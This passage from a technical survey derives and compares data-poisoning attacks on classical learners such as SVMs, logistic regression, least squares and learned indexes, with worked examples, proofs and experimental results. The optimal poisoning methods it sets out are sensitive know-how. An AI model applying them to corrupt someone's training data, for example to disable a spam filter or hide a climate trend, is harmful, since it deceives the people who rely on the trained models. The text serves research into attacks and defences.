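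For SVMs, Mei and Zhu give the derivative of w with respect to xᵢ as αᵢyᵢ, under "suitable conditions". The formula treats αᵢ as fixed while the data move, which is accurate when no point lies exactly on the margin but can otherwise give the wrong direction. Suppose C = 1 and there is one feature, with a positive point at 3 and a negative point at −3. Both points are on the margin with α = 1/18, and the SVM learns the weight 1/3. Moving the points to ±2 raises the weight to 1/2, because the margin narrows and the score has to increase more steeply. With α fixed at 1/18, the formula predicts a fall to 2/9.

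The method nevertheless reached its target on real data. Mei and Zhu used 1,600 wines, each with 11 measured features and a label for good or poor quality, and tried to make alcohol look like the only feature that matters. To obtain the target weights, they relabelled each wine according to whether its alcohol content was above average, then trained a second SVM on those labels. The attack, which could change features but not labels, reduced the attacker risk to zero with an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved every wine to the nearest point where the target model had no hinge loss, required an effort of 515. As expected, the optimised attack mostly changed the alcohol values.

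### Logistic regression and the word "credit"

The logistic loss is never completely flat, so every example has at least a slight influence on a logistic regression model. Leaving out the bias term and writing σᵢ for the probability that the model assigns to example i's own label, the KKT condition is

$$\mu w=\sum_i(1-\sigma_i)\,y_i\,x_i$$

where μ is the strength of the penalty. The better the model already fits an example, the smaller its pull, 1 − σᵢ. The derivative is

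$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_i}=H^{-1}\Big[(1-\sigma_i)\,y_i\,I-\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,x_iw^{\top}\Big],\qquad H=\sum_k\sigma_k(1-\sigma_k)\,x_kx_k^{\top}+\mu I$$

The first term in the brackets comes from changing the direction of the example's pull, and the second from changing its strength. The penalty makes H always invertible, so the difficulty with margin points doesn't arise.

Mei and Zhu tested this on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, such as the frequencies of particular words. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. Erasing the word from every email takes an effort of 390. The optimised attack took an effort of only 232, by lowering the frequency of "credit" in spam and raising it in legitimate mail. This takes less effort because the filter stops using a word once the word no longer helps to separate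 the two kinds of mail, which can happen long before the word disappears.

The efforts in the two experiments are not comparable, because the experiments use different features and different values of ρ. In both, the attacker could change the features of every training example, which is much more access than most real attackers have.

Mei and Zhu also studied how to poison a collection of documents to manipulate the topics found by latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that groups words that tend to occur together.

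### Least squares and the shape of the attack

For ordinary least squares, an attacker who may change only the labels can solve the problem exactly. Suppose that the victim fits a line to points (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the attacker wants the slope b to become zero. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the labels, so changing each yᵢ by δᵢ changes the slope by

$$\sum_i a_i\delta_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{x_i-\bar x}{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}$$

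where x̄ is the average of the x values. The attacker has to choose δ so that this sum equals −b. Points far from the average have the largest aᵢ, and therefore the most leverage over the slope.

If effort is the total squared change, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |Σaᵢδᵢ| ≤ ‖a‖‖δ‖, with equality only when δ is proportional to a. The optimal attack is therefore

$$\delta=-\frac{b}{\|a\|^{2}}\,a$$

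and it moves every point except those with x exactly at the average. If effort is the total absolute change, each unit spent on point i changes the slope by |aᵢ|, however much the attacker has already spent there. It is then best to spend everything on the point with the largest |aᵢ|, which must move by |b|/|aᵢ|.

For example, five points at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with labels 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 have a slope of −1. The values of aᵢ are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives the best attack under each of these measures and under a third, which counts only the largest change to any single point.

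| Effort measure | Changes to the five labels | Total squared change | Total absolute change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Absolute | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest | −5/3, −5/3, 0, 5/3, 5/3 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

All three attacks produce a slope of exactly zero. (Lowering the label at x = −2 by 5 would work as well as raising the one at x = 2.) Each attack is the best by its own measure of effort, but by each of the other two measures, at least one other attack is better. The optimal attack is therefore undefined until a measure of effort is chosen, and that choice determines whether the attack slightly tilts the whole dataset or creates one large outlier.

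Mei and Zhu tested the squared and absolute measures of effort on a climate record, which counts the days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. The least-squares slope is −0.1 days per year, a warming trend that the attacker wanted to hide. With squared effort, the best attack tilted the whole record until the fitted line was flat. By the formula above, this takes about five days off the count for 1900, adds about five for 2000, and changes the years between by less. With absolute effort, the attack changed only the last year. By the same formula, that change is about 170 extra frozen days, which anyone who looked at the record would notice.

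The attacker's problem can also be solved exactly for some forecasting models. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) studied an autoregressive model, which predicts each value of a series as a weighted sum of the preceding ones. Their attacker alters the recent values fed to a fixed model instead of the data used to train it. The forecasts are linear in the altered values, so the attacker's problem is convex with squared risk and squared effort.

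### Does gradient descent find the best attack?

Outside such cases, gradient descent may stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the objective worse but a large one would improve it. Mei and Zhu state that their SVM attack avoids this because the problem is convex, and refer to a longer technical report for the proof. This can't be true of the bilevel problem in general, because the two-point SVM is a counterexample.

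Put the points at ±3 again, with C = 1, and let the attacker want a weight of 2 with ρ = 0.2. If the attacker moves the points to ±a, the SVM learns the weight 1/a, as long as a is at least 0.707. (For smaller a, the limit C on each point's influence makes the weight fall again.) The attacker's objective is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1a-2\right)^2+0.2\,(a-3)^2$$

The objective starts at 1.39. Gradient descent with the exact derivative moves the points inwards and stops at a ≈ 2.2, where the objective is 1.32 and the weight is only 0.45. The best attack has a ≈ 0.707, with an objective of 1.22 and a weight of 1.41. Gradient descent with small steps doesn't reach it because the objective rises to 1.34 in between, near a = 1.5. This rise also shows that the objective isn't convex. The problem becomes convex if every αᵢ is held fixed, as in the simplified gradient formula, because w is then linear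 in the data.

The wine attack reached zero risk and beat the naive attack by 28%, but the experiment doesn't show whether another attack requires even less effort. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) similarly notes that nobody certified the attack in the spam experiment as globally optimal.

Costa and colleagues look for certificates that an attack is optimal. Their attacker adds points with fixed labels and chooses the features that maximise the model's loss on the clean data. Certifying an attack requires an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. If the best attack found reaches this bound, it is optimal.

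The KKT conditions are awkward for this purpose because they contain the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is neither convex nor concave. Costa and colleagues replace σ(s) for each example with a free variable p between 0 and 1, and define the gap

$$\log(1+e^{s})+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)-ps$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when p = σ(s). Requiring the gaps to add up to at most zero therefore forces every p to equal its σ(s). The KKT condition also turns the sum of the products ps into a multiple of the squared length of the coefficient vector, which makes the requirement convex. After a change of variables, the only non-convex parts left are a few kinds of product, mainly between model coefficients and the features of the poisoned points. SCIP, an open-source solver, can bound these products by dividing the possible values into smaller and smaller boxes.

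On eight datasets, with a limit of one hour per problem, this version gave much tighter upper bounds than the ordinary KKT version. Certifying an attack as optimal remained difficult, but a local solver with five random starting points found damaging attacks quickly, taking less than a second on average for seven of the datasets and between 8 and 68 seconds for Spambase. Adding poisoned points equal to 5% of the training set lowered test accuracy by 26 percentage points on Spambase and 13 on a dataset of banknotes, but by only 1.4 on a breast cancer dataset.

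*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) extends the gradient approach to learners that Mei and Zhu's method does not cover, whose training objectives are convex but may have corners or several equally good solutions. In those cases, the trained model can change abruptly with the data, so the derivative may not exist. Its method adds two smoothing terms to the training problem, averages gradient information from several nearby points, and gradually removes the smoothing.

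One test attacked the elastic net, a linear regression that penalises both the absolute and the squared size of its weights. The attacker could change the labels of 100 training examples, with the total change limited to about 3% of the size of the label vector. The attack raised the error on a validation set from 8.48 to about 17, while the best of 2,000 random changes within the same limit raised it only to 11.3. The attack took about three seconds with five gradients per step, and using 101 gradients made it slower but no stronger.

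Solla and Royset prove convergence only to stationary points, where no small change helps to first order, so their algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. In another experiment, they used a closely related algorithm to tune the elastic net's two penalty strengths, a problem small enough to check against a 21-by-21 grid of settings. The algorithm often found a better solution than the grid did, but it occasionally stopped at a solution more than 20% worse.

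### Changes that cannot be gradual

Gradient methods don't apply directly when the attacker has to flip a label or replace one category with another, because these values can't change by small amounts. Trying every combination is infeasible beyond small datasets, since 100 labels can be flipped in 2¹⁰⁰ ways.

*Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) makes label flipping manageable by changing the attacker's objective to how well the target model fits the poisoned data, rather than which model the learner will end up with. Flipping a label then has a fixed gain, which is the target model's loss on the old label minus its loss on the new one. For logistic regression, the gain is −yz, where y is the old label (1 or −1) and z is the target model's score. The most valuable labels to flip are therefore those where z is opposite in sign to y and largest in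 magnitude.

If each flip also has a cost, the attacker has to choose the set of flips with the largest total gain that fits the budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general, but when all flips cost the same, the attacker can simply take those with the largest gains until the budget runs out. When costs differ, a greedy algorithm that keeps adding the flip with the highest gain per unit of cost achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible total gain.

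That guarantee requires a final step, missing from Mei and Zhu's description, that compares the greedy choice with the best single flip and keeps the better one. Suppose the budget is 10 and there are two possible flips. The first has gain 2 and uses 1 unit of the budget, and the second has gain 10 and uses all 10. The greedy rule takes the first flip and then has too little budget left for the second, so it gets 2 out of a possible 10.

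The guarantee also applies only to the substitute objective. Mei and Zhu acknowledge that a good fit to the target doesn't ensure that the learner will choose it, since another model may fit the poisoned data even better. The substitute worked well in their experiment, which used 699 breast cancer records. The attack tried to reverse the sign of one feature's weight, so that a doctor reading the model would draw the opposite conclusion about that feature. Flipping a label had a random cost between 1 and 10. For both logistic regression and an SVM, the greedy attack moved the weight towards its target much faster than random flips did, while the other weights kept their signs and changed by at most 0.2. However, the budget of 700 was generous, at about 18% of the expected cost of flipping every label.

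*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* stays closer to the original question by looking for the label flips that maximise the SVM's actual classification error, but it needs heuristics to keep the computation tractable.

The greedy guarantee holds for a broader class of objectives, submodular functions, in which each added item contributes less the more items the attacker already has. Mei and Zhu's example is an attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new item the label of the most similar training item. The attacker picks items from a pool, labels them all positive and adds them to the training set. Each added item changes the labels in a region of new items from negative to positive. These regions can overlap, so an item contributes less when others already cover part of its region. The objective here is the attacker's real objective, the share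 of new items whose label changes.

In a test on classifying handwritten digits as 1s or 7s, the attacker added 40 images, less than 1% of the training set. All were 7s labelled as 1s, and they changed the classifier's labels for roughly 4% of the validation images. The algorithm avoided unusual 7s, because few other images are close enough to be affected, and 7s in the most crowded regions, because correctly labelled 7s are always close by. In a test on hotel reviews, 40 additions made up about 2% of the training set and changed roughly 14% of the classifier's labels.

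Changing categorical features is harder, because the gain from one change depends on the others. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem on house-price and healthcare data. The house records have 19 categorical features, so a single poisoned record has at least 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) possible combinations of categories. The learner's KKT conditions still hold, but a solver must also search over the categories. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, found the optimal attack only for toy problems with one poisoned record and at most two numerical and two categorical features.

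For problems of realistic size, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues alternate between two steps. They optimise the numerical features with a local solver, then switch each poisoned record to the categories with the highest or the lowest weights, whichever increases the error more. Compared with an earlier attack that changed only numerical features, their method raised the model's error on the training data by 5–9% for house prices and 1–4% for healthcare. With a weaker penalty on the weights, the increase for house prices was 22–36%.

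Gradients can still help to narrow a discrete search. In *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who wants the model to give a chosen label to one particular record, such as a patient's medical history. Their algorithm copies the training records most similar to this target record. For each copy, it uses the gradient of the model's output to shortlist the most influential features, tries changes to them, and keeps the changes that score best. One of their scores favours changes that bring the model's prediction for the copy closer to its prediction for the target record. The algorithm then adds the altered copies to the training set, retrains the model, and starts another round if the target record doesn't yet have the desired label. Each round takes less computation than an exhaustive search, but the algorithm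 isn't guaranteed to use the fewest possible records.

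## How can an attacker who may only add examples reach a chosen model?

Attackers can usually add examples but not alter existing ones, so the added examples have to outweigh the clean data.

The gradient attacks described so far search for damaging data and retrain the model at every step to measure the data's effect. An attacker who first chooses which model the learner should produce can skip most of that work.

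### Cancelling the clean data

With a convex loss and the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², the learner returns the target θ* exactly when the KKT condition holds there:

$$\lambda\theta^{*}+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_0}\nabla\ell(\theta^{*};x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla\ell(\theta^{*};x,y)=0$$

The first sum covers the clean data D₀, and the second covers the added points D_p. Once the attacker has fixed θ*, the first two terms are a constant vector, g. The attacker then no longer has to solve a bilevel problem and only needs to find points whose gradients add up to −g.

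For example, suppose a learner averages its training numbers, which is the same as minimising the total of ½(θ − x)². It has ten clean examples, all equal to 0. The attacker may add any numbers between −1 and 1 and wants the learner to return 0.5. At that target, each clean example has a gradient of 0.5, so g = 5. An added number x has a gradient of 0.5 − x, which is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −0.5. The attacker therefore needs at least ten added points to cancel g, and ten 1s cancel it exactly.

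*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the KKT attack, which is based on this condition. The attack minimises the squared length of the left-hand side, so it still returns the closest approximation when exact cancellation is impossible.

Koh and colleagues' attacker wants a high error rate but has no particular parameters in mind, so the attack starts by choosing a target, which they call decoy parameters. Good decoy parameters have a high error on test data but a low loss on the clean training data. If their clean loss were high, some other model would probably fit the combined clean and added data better, and the learner would pick that one. To generate candidates, they select test examples by their loss, flip the labels, add several copies of each to the clean data, and train on the result. They varied the selection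 and the number of copies to get 99 candidates for the Enron spam dataset. They then dropped every candidate that had both lower test error and higher training loss than another, ran the attack with each of the remaining 48, and kept the most damaging result.

The KKT attack needs much less computation than a gradient attack. On Enron, where both attacks also had to get past filters for unusual data, the KKT attack took 27 seconds on two processor cores to raise the test error to 17%. The gradient attack took 286 minutes and needed a graphics card.

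### Why are two distinct points enough?

The KKT attack is fast partly because it searches for only two distinct points, however many copies it will add. Koh and colleagues proved that two points are enough when the victim is a two-class SVM or logistic regression. If some set of n added points produces a given model, then at most n copies of two distinct points, one per class, produce it too. The theorem assumes that the permitted examples of each class form a convex set, so any point between two permitted points is also permitted.

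For an SVM, the proof uses averaging. Each positive example x with a score below 1 contributes −x to the gradient, so a group of them contributes minus their sum. Replacing every example in the group with the group's average leaves that contribution unchanged. The average is allowed because the set of permitted points is convex, and its score is also below 1 because scores are linear. The earlier SVM teaching set could therefore use either three different points or three copies of their average.

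Logistic regression needs a weighted average, because an example pulls less strongly as its score rises. Koh and colleagues weight each example by its pull and show that replacing the examples with their average never requires more copies. Suppose there is one feature, the target weight is 1, and the attack contains positive examples at 1 and 3. They pull with strengths 0.269 and 0.047, so their weighted average is 1.3. An example at 1.3 pulls with strength 0.214, so 1.48 copies of it replace the original two. The theorem allows fractional copies, but a real attacker has to round. For an SVM with k classes, k(k − 1) distinct points are enough.

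With n₊ copies of a positive point x₊ and n₋ copies of a negative point x₋, the attack on an SVM becomes

$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-}\ \|g-n_+x_++n_-x_-\|^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*\top}x_+\le 1,\ \ \theta^{*\top}x_-\ge -1$$

The constraints keep both points where the hinge loss has a nonzero slope. For fixed n₊ and n₋ the problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the global optimum. The attacker repeats this for several splits of the budget between the classes (Koh and colleagues tried seven). *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) later solved the same cancellation problem by gradient descent on the locations of all the added points.

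In the KKT attack, the attacker has to choose the number of points in advance and start again to try another number. The attack also does not guarantee how close the learner gets to the target when the gradients do not cancel exactly.

### Adding one point at a time

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks*, avoid both weaknesses with an online attack, meaning one that picks its points one after another:

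1. Train the model on the clean data plus the points added so far.
2. Find the permitted example on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
3. Add that example and repeat, until the current model is close enough to the target or the budget runs out.

In each round, the attacker adds the point whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target. In the averaging example, the learner starts at 0. The number 1 has a loss of 0.5 under the learner's model and 0.125 under the target, and this difference of 0.375 is the largest any permitted number gives. Adding a 1 moves the learner to 1/11, and 1 is still the best choice. After ten rounds, the learner reaches the target of 0.5.

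The largest difference found in step 2 also measures how far the attack still has to go. Suya and colleagues call it the loss-based distance:

$$\Delta(\theta,\theta^{*})=\max_{x,y}\ \big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta^{*};x,y)\big]$$

In the example, the loss-based distance starts at 0.375, falls to 0.13 after four points and 0.014 after nine, and is zero after ten. Swapping the two models can change it, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. From 0.5 to 0, for instance, it is 0.625. If it is small in both directions, the two models have nearly the same loss on every possible example. For the hinge loss, a small loss-based distance also means that the parameters are close.

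The attacker can save time by retraining less often. On a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s, adding two copies of the chosen point per round cut the running time by about half and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7%.

### Why does the online attack converge?

The proof uses a game from online learning. In each round, a player picks a model, then sees a loss function and incurs that model's loss. The player's regret is their total loss minus the total loss of the best single model over all the rounds. One standard strategy, follow-the-leader, always picks the model with the lowest total loss so far. A learner that retrains on all its data follows this strategy.

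Let the first loss function be the total loss L on the clean data, and let each later one be the loss on the next poisoned point. The target is a single model, so it cannot pay less than the best single model does. The learner's total therefore exceeds the target's by at most the regret, α(T), where T is the number of poisoned points. On the clean data the learner is ahead, because the clean model θ_c has a lower loss than the target. On each poisoned point the learner is behind by exactly Δ(θ_t, θ*), where θ_t is the model at round t, because that is how the attack chose the point. Putting these together for a learner without a penalty gives

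$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta(\theta_t,\theta^{*})\ \le\ \alpha(T)+L(\theta^{*};D_0)-L(\theta_c;D_0)$$

If the loss or the penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the regret grows only as fast as log T. Dividing by T shows that the average distance shrinks at a rate of (log T)/T. A penalty adds a constant factor and, on the right side, a fixed term equal to the difference between the two models' penalties. The theorem in the paper's main text leaves out this term and the proof in the appendix includes it, but the rate is the same in both.

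The theorem's wording also overstates the result by implying that the final model is sure to be this close. The proof shows only that at least one of the T models is, because the closest must be at least as close as the average. This is enough for an attacker, who measures the distance in every round and can stop at the closest model.

The guarantee is useful only if the target is attainable, meaning that some permitted training data would produce it. For instance, numbers no larger than 1 can't have an average of 1.5. The inequality also implies that an attainable target needs few added examples if its loss on the clean data is not much above the clean model's. This supports the way Koh and colleagues choose their decoys.

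The abstract of the 2020 version gives a slower rate than the theorem, with the distance inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, T. The two are compatible because the theorem's rate, (log T)/T, is stronger and implies the abstract's. Ignoring constants, 10,000 points give about 0.0009 by the theorem's rate and 0.01 by the abstract's. The square-root rate is usual in online learning for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. The abstract of the published version, *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2021), omits the square-root rate.

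Other methods can have similar guarantees. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025), which studies attacks on intelligent transport systems, proves that a descent method using one-sided derivatives can converge to an attainable target. The proof requires, among other conditions, that small changes in the data cause only proportionally small changes in the learned model.

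### How many points must any attack use?

Convergence shows that the attack will work with enough added points. Suya and colleagues also prove a minimum number of points that any attack needs, by comparing the target with a rival model θ. If the rival has a lower loss than the target on the clean data, the added points must offset that difference, and each point can offset only a limited amount. The same reasoning explains why the attacker in the earlier threshold example needed about 401 added examples.

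Suya and colleagues consider a learner that minimises its average loss plus a penalty C_R·R(θ). With N clean examples, reaching θ* takes at least this many points:

$$|D_p|\ \ge\ \sup_{\theta}\ \frac{L(\theta^{*};D_0)-L(\theta;D_0)+N C_R\,\big(R(\theta^{*})-R(\theta)\big)}{\sup_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta^{*};x,y)\big]+C_R\,\big(R(\theta)-R(\theta^{*})\big)}$$

The numerator is the rival's lead on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one added point can subtract from that lead. With fewer added points than this ratio, the rival still has the lower total, so the learner does not choose the target. The penalty appears in the denominator because, when the loss is an average, each new example also increases the penalty's weight in the total.

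Every rival gives a valid lower bound, but some bounds are much higher than others. In the averaging example, the clean model leads by 1.25 and a single point can reduce that lead by at most 0.375, so the attacker needs at least four points. The attack's model after nine points, 9/19, leads by only 0.128, but a single point can reduce that lead by at most 0.0135. The ratio is 9.5, so the attacker needs at least ten points. Suya and colleagues therefore calculate the bound for every model that their attack passes through and keep the highest.

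They tested the attack on SVMs with three datasets. Adult contains census records, from which the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the attacker wanted it to classify a whole cluster of low earners as high earners. On MNIST 1–7 (handwritten digits) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), the attacker aimed for a chosen overall error rate. The attack stops near the target model rather than exactly on it, so each bound in the table is for the model the attack produced.

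| Target | Clean examples | Points used | Lower bound | Bound as share of points used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first cluster | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 89% |
| Adult, second cluster | 15,682 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 87% |
| Adult, third cluster | 15,682 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 86% |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 | 50% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 13,007 | 5,458 | 3,850 | 71% |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 | 79% |
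| Dogfish, 10% error | 1,800 | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 1,800 | 89 | 45 | 51% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 | 49% |

On Adult the attack is close to optimal, since no other attack could produce the same models with even 15% fewer points. On Dogfish, and for the mildest MNIST target, the lower bound on the number of points needed is only about half the number the attack used, so either another attack could succeed with far fewer points or the bound is too low. Suya and colleagues suspect that a better attack exists, because the bound peaked in the middle of each run and running longer did not raise it. This evidence is fairly weak, since a model that the attack never passes through might still give a higher bound.

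### Which attack gets closer to its target?

Suya and colleagues ran the KKT attack on the same targets. They set the number of added points to what their own attack needed to get close to the target, which may slightly favour their attack. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Accuracy after the attack (%) | SVM, KKT attack | SVM, online attack | Logistic regression, KKT attack | Logistic regression, online attack |
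|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first cluster | 15.4 | 0.5 | 24.3 | 0.4 |
| Adult, second cluster | 6.9 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.5 |
| Adult, third cluster | 20.3 | 0.3 | 60.2 | 0.6 |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 82.7 | 85.9 | 97.1 | 87.1 |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 71.8 | 71.7 | 99.5 | 72.5 |

Against SVMs, the two attacks raise the overall error about equally well, with the KKT attack slightly better on MNIST. On the Adult clusters, the online attack does better at the full budget, though not at every smaller one. With 80% of the points, the KKT attack cut accuracy on the first cluster to 1.1%, against 2.7% for the online attack, but with the full budget, accuracy under the KKT attack rose to 15.4%. Suya and colleagues think the KKT attack is erratic because it is meant to reach the target exactly, often with fewer points than that takes. In the online attack, each point is chosen only to get closer to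 the target.

The KKT attack mostly fails against logistic regression. On Dogfish it left the model more accurate than the clean one, which scored 98.5%. The two-point theorem covers logistic regression, so suitable points exist, up to rounding, whenever the target is reachable within the budget, but they are hard to find. The hinge loss has gradient −yx inside the margin, which is linear in x and makes the SVM problem convex. The logistic gradient multiplies −yx by a factor that also depends on x, which makes the objective highly non-convex.

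The online attack still has some of this difficulty, because the difference between two logistic losses is hard to maximise. But it is a much easier function to search, and gradient steps from random starting points worked well. If the search always finds at least a fixed fraction of the largest difference, a similar convergence guarantee still holds. The lower bound requires the exact maximum, so there are no such bounds for logistic regression.

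### A case where the best poison has a known form

*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) derives where the best poisoned points must go for one very simple learner, the line fitted by a learned index. Databases use learned indexes to find records quickly. The line predicts a key's position in the sorted list, and the index then searches around that position. Larger prediction errors make the search longer. The attacker here has no target model and tries to maximize the line's mean squared error.

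The attacker chooses which keys to add but not their labels, because a key's label is its rank in the list. A new key raises the rank of every larger key by one. Sato and colleagues require the added keys to lie between the smallest and largest legitimate keys so that they are not obvious outliers.

Earlier researchers observed that the best single poisoned key always sits right next to a legitimate one, and this has since been proved. As the poisoned key moves through the gap between two neighbouring keys, no key's rank changes, and the error of the fitted line either falls, rises, or falls and then rises. The maximum is therefore at one end of the gap. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the best addition is 12, which raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.30.

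With several poisoned keys, each one in an optimal attack is next to a legitimate key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other poisoned keys. The proof is similar, because sliding an isolated block of poisoned keys in one direction or the other always increases the error. For n legitimate keys and k poisoned ones, this leaves at most

$$\binom{2n-2+k}{k}$$

attacks to check, however far apart the keys are. For seven keys and two additions, that is 91.

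A greedy attack, which adds the best single key at each step, does not always find the best combination. In the example, it adds 12 and then 10, for an error of 0.56. The best pair is 37 and 38, with an error of 0.60, although neither key is the best choice alone. In 3,000 tests small enough to solve exactly, with 50 legitimate keys and at most five poisoned ones, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93% of the largest possible error.

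For larger problems, Sato and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the damage by again fixing part of the model, here the slope of the line. They let the attacker see the slope before choosing keys, and also allow duplicate keys. For a fixed slope, the worst attack puts all the poison on one key or divides it between the two ends. With 1,000 keys, the greedy attack reached at least 80% of this upper bound in every test, and 97% on average. Adding poisoned keys equal to 20% of the legitimate ones made lookups up to 1.6 times slower, while adding the same number of random keys made almost no difference.

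## When is a target model out of an attacker's reach?

Some learners will produce any target model after a single well-chosen addition to the training set, while others need so much poisoned data that many targets are out of reach for an attacker who can add only a limited amount. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) explain the difference with a property they call poisoning reachability.

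Suppose the learner has no penalty, and let ḡ be the average gradient of the loss over the N clean examples, computed at the target θ*. The poisoning ratio ε is the number of added examples divided by N. The target is reachable at ratio ε if some mixture of permitted examples has an average gradient ḡₚ such that

$$\bar g+\varepsilon\,\bar g_p=0$$

This is the KKT attack's cancellation condition divided by N. It makes the target a stationary point of training, which for a convex loss is also a minimum. If a target is reachable at one ratio, it is reachable at every higher ratio, because the attacker can use copies of the clean and poisoned examples, in their existing proportions, as the extra poisoned examples, and the gradients of these copies also cancel.

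### Why is least squares so easy to steer?

For the loss ½(θᵀx − y)², the gradient is (θᵀx − y)x. An attacker who can choose any label y can make this gradient as large as necessary, so one example can cancel the gradient of any amount of clean data.

For instance, suppose a learner fits a line through the origin to 1,000 clean examples that all lie on y = x, with x equal to 1 or −1. The attacker wants a slope of −1. At that slope, each clean example has a gradient of −2, so the total is −2,000. Adding a single example at x = 1 with the label −2,001 contributes a gradient of 2,000, which cancels that total. The fitted slope becomes (1,000 − 2,001)/1,001 = −1.

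Statisticians have long known that one outlier can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. Lu, Kamath and Yu show that an attacker can also choose where the fit ends up, at any positive poisoning ratio and with or without a penalty. In their test on a small synthetic dataset, the attack reached its target at every ratio tested. At lower ratios, the poisoned points were farther from the clean data.

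This freedom depends on extreme labels. If labels must stay between −1 and 1, an example can contribute a gradient of at most ¼ in the right direction, which it does at x = −½ with the label 1. The attacker must then add 8,000 examples instead of one.

### Why does logistic regression have a threshold?

In logistic regression, the useful quantity is an example's margin under the target, m = y·θ*ᵀx, which is positive when the target classifies the example correctly. The example's gradient is −yx/(1 + eᵐ), and its inner product with θ* is −m/(1 + eᵐ). This can never be lower than about −0.2785, the constant that also appears in Liu and Zhu's teaching dimension. Taking the inner product of the reachability condition with θ* therefore gives

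$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \tau=\max\left\{\frac{\theta^{*\top}\bar g}{0.2785},\,0\right\}$$

Below the threshold τ, no poisoned data can produce the target, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to find them.

The inner product θ*ᵀḡ is the rate at which the clean loss rises when all the target's parameters grow in proportion. It is large for a target that is confidently wrong about the clean data, because shrinking the parameters would reduce the loss from those mistakes. The poisoned examples have to stop the parameters from shrinking, and each can contribute only a limited amount. Growing the parameters barely lowers an example's loss if its margin is small, or if its margin is so large that the loss is already near zero. As in the teaching problem, an example contributes most at a margin of about 1.28.

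The attacker has no such problem in directions perpendicular to θ*, because adding a perpendicular component to an example's features leaves its margin unchanged but can make its gradient as large as the attacker likes.

The threshold is also sufficient if θ*ᵀḡ is positive and the attacker can use any input. To see why, put every poisoned example at x = αḡ and label it positive. All the gradients are now parallel to ḡ, so the attacker only has to find a number α that satisfies

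$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha}{1+\exp(\alpha\,\theta^{*\top}\bar g)}=1$$

A solution exists exactly when ε is at least τ. If θ*ᵀḡ is zero or negative, the target is reachable for every positive ε, but α grows roughly as 1/ε, so a small attack requires very large inputs.

Computing τ takes one pass over the clean data and no training. Suya and colleagues' lower bound gives the same number if the rival model is a very slightly shrunken copy of the target.

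The constant differs for other losses. It is 1 for the hinge loss and 0 for a smoothed version of the perceptron loss, which is zero on every correctly classified example. With this smoothed loss, no amount of poison can produce a target that makes mistakes on the clean data. Lu, Kamath and Yu note that the loss may not be sensible to train with, so it offers little practical defence.

They tested the threshold on 200 points arranged like the logical OR function, which logistic regression normally classifies perfectly. Their target models misclassified every point. The attack reduced accuracy from 100% to zero when the ratio reached each target's threshold, and failed below it. Tests with ten features and with handwritten 1s and 7s gave similar results, but matched the threshold less closely. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding the right poisoned points in higher dimensions.

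### One inequality for teaching and poisoning

The threshold applies when there is clean data but no penalty, while the teaching dimension applies when there is a penalty and no clean data. The two can be combined in a short derivation, which neither paper contains.

Let the learner minimise the total logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², and let G be the sum of the clean gradients at θ*. With n added examples, the KKT condition is

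$$G+\lambda\theta^{*}-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{y_jx_j}{1+e^{m_j}}=0$$

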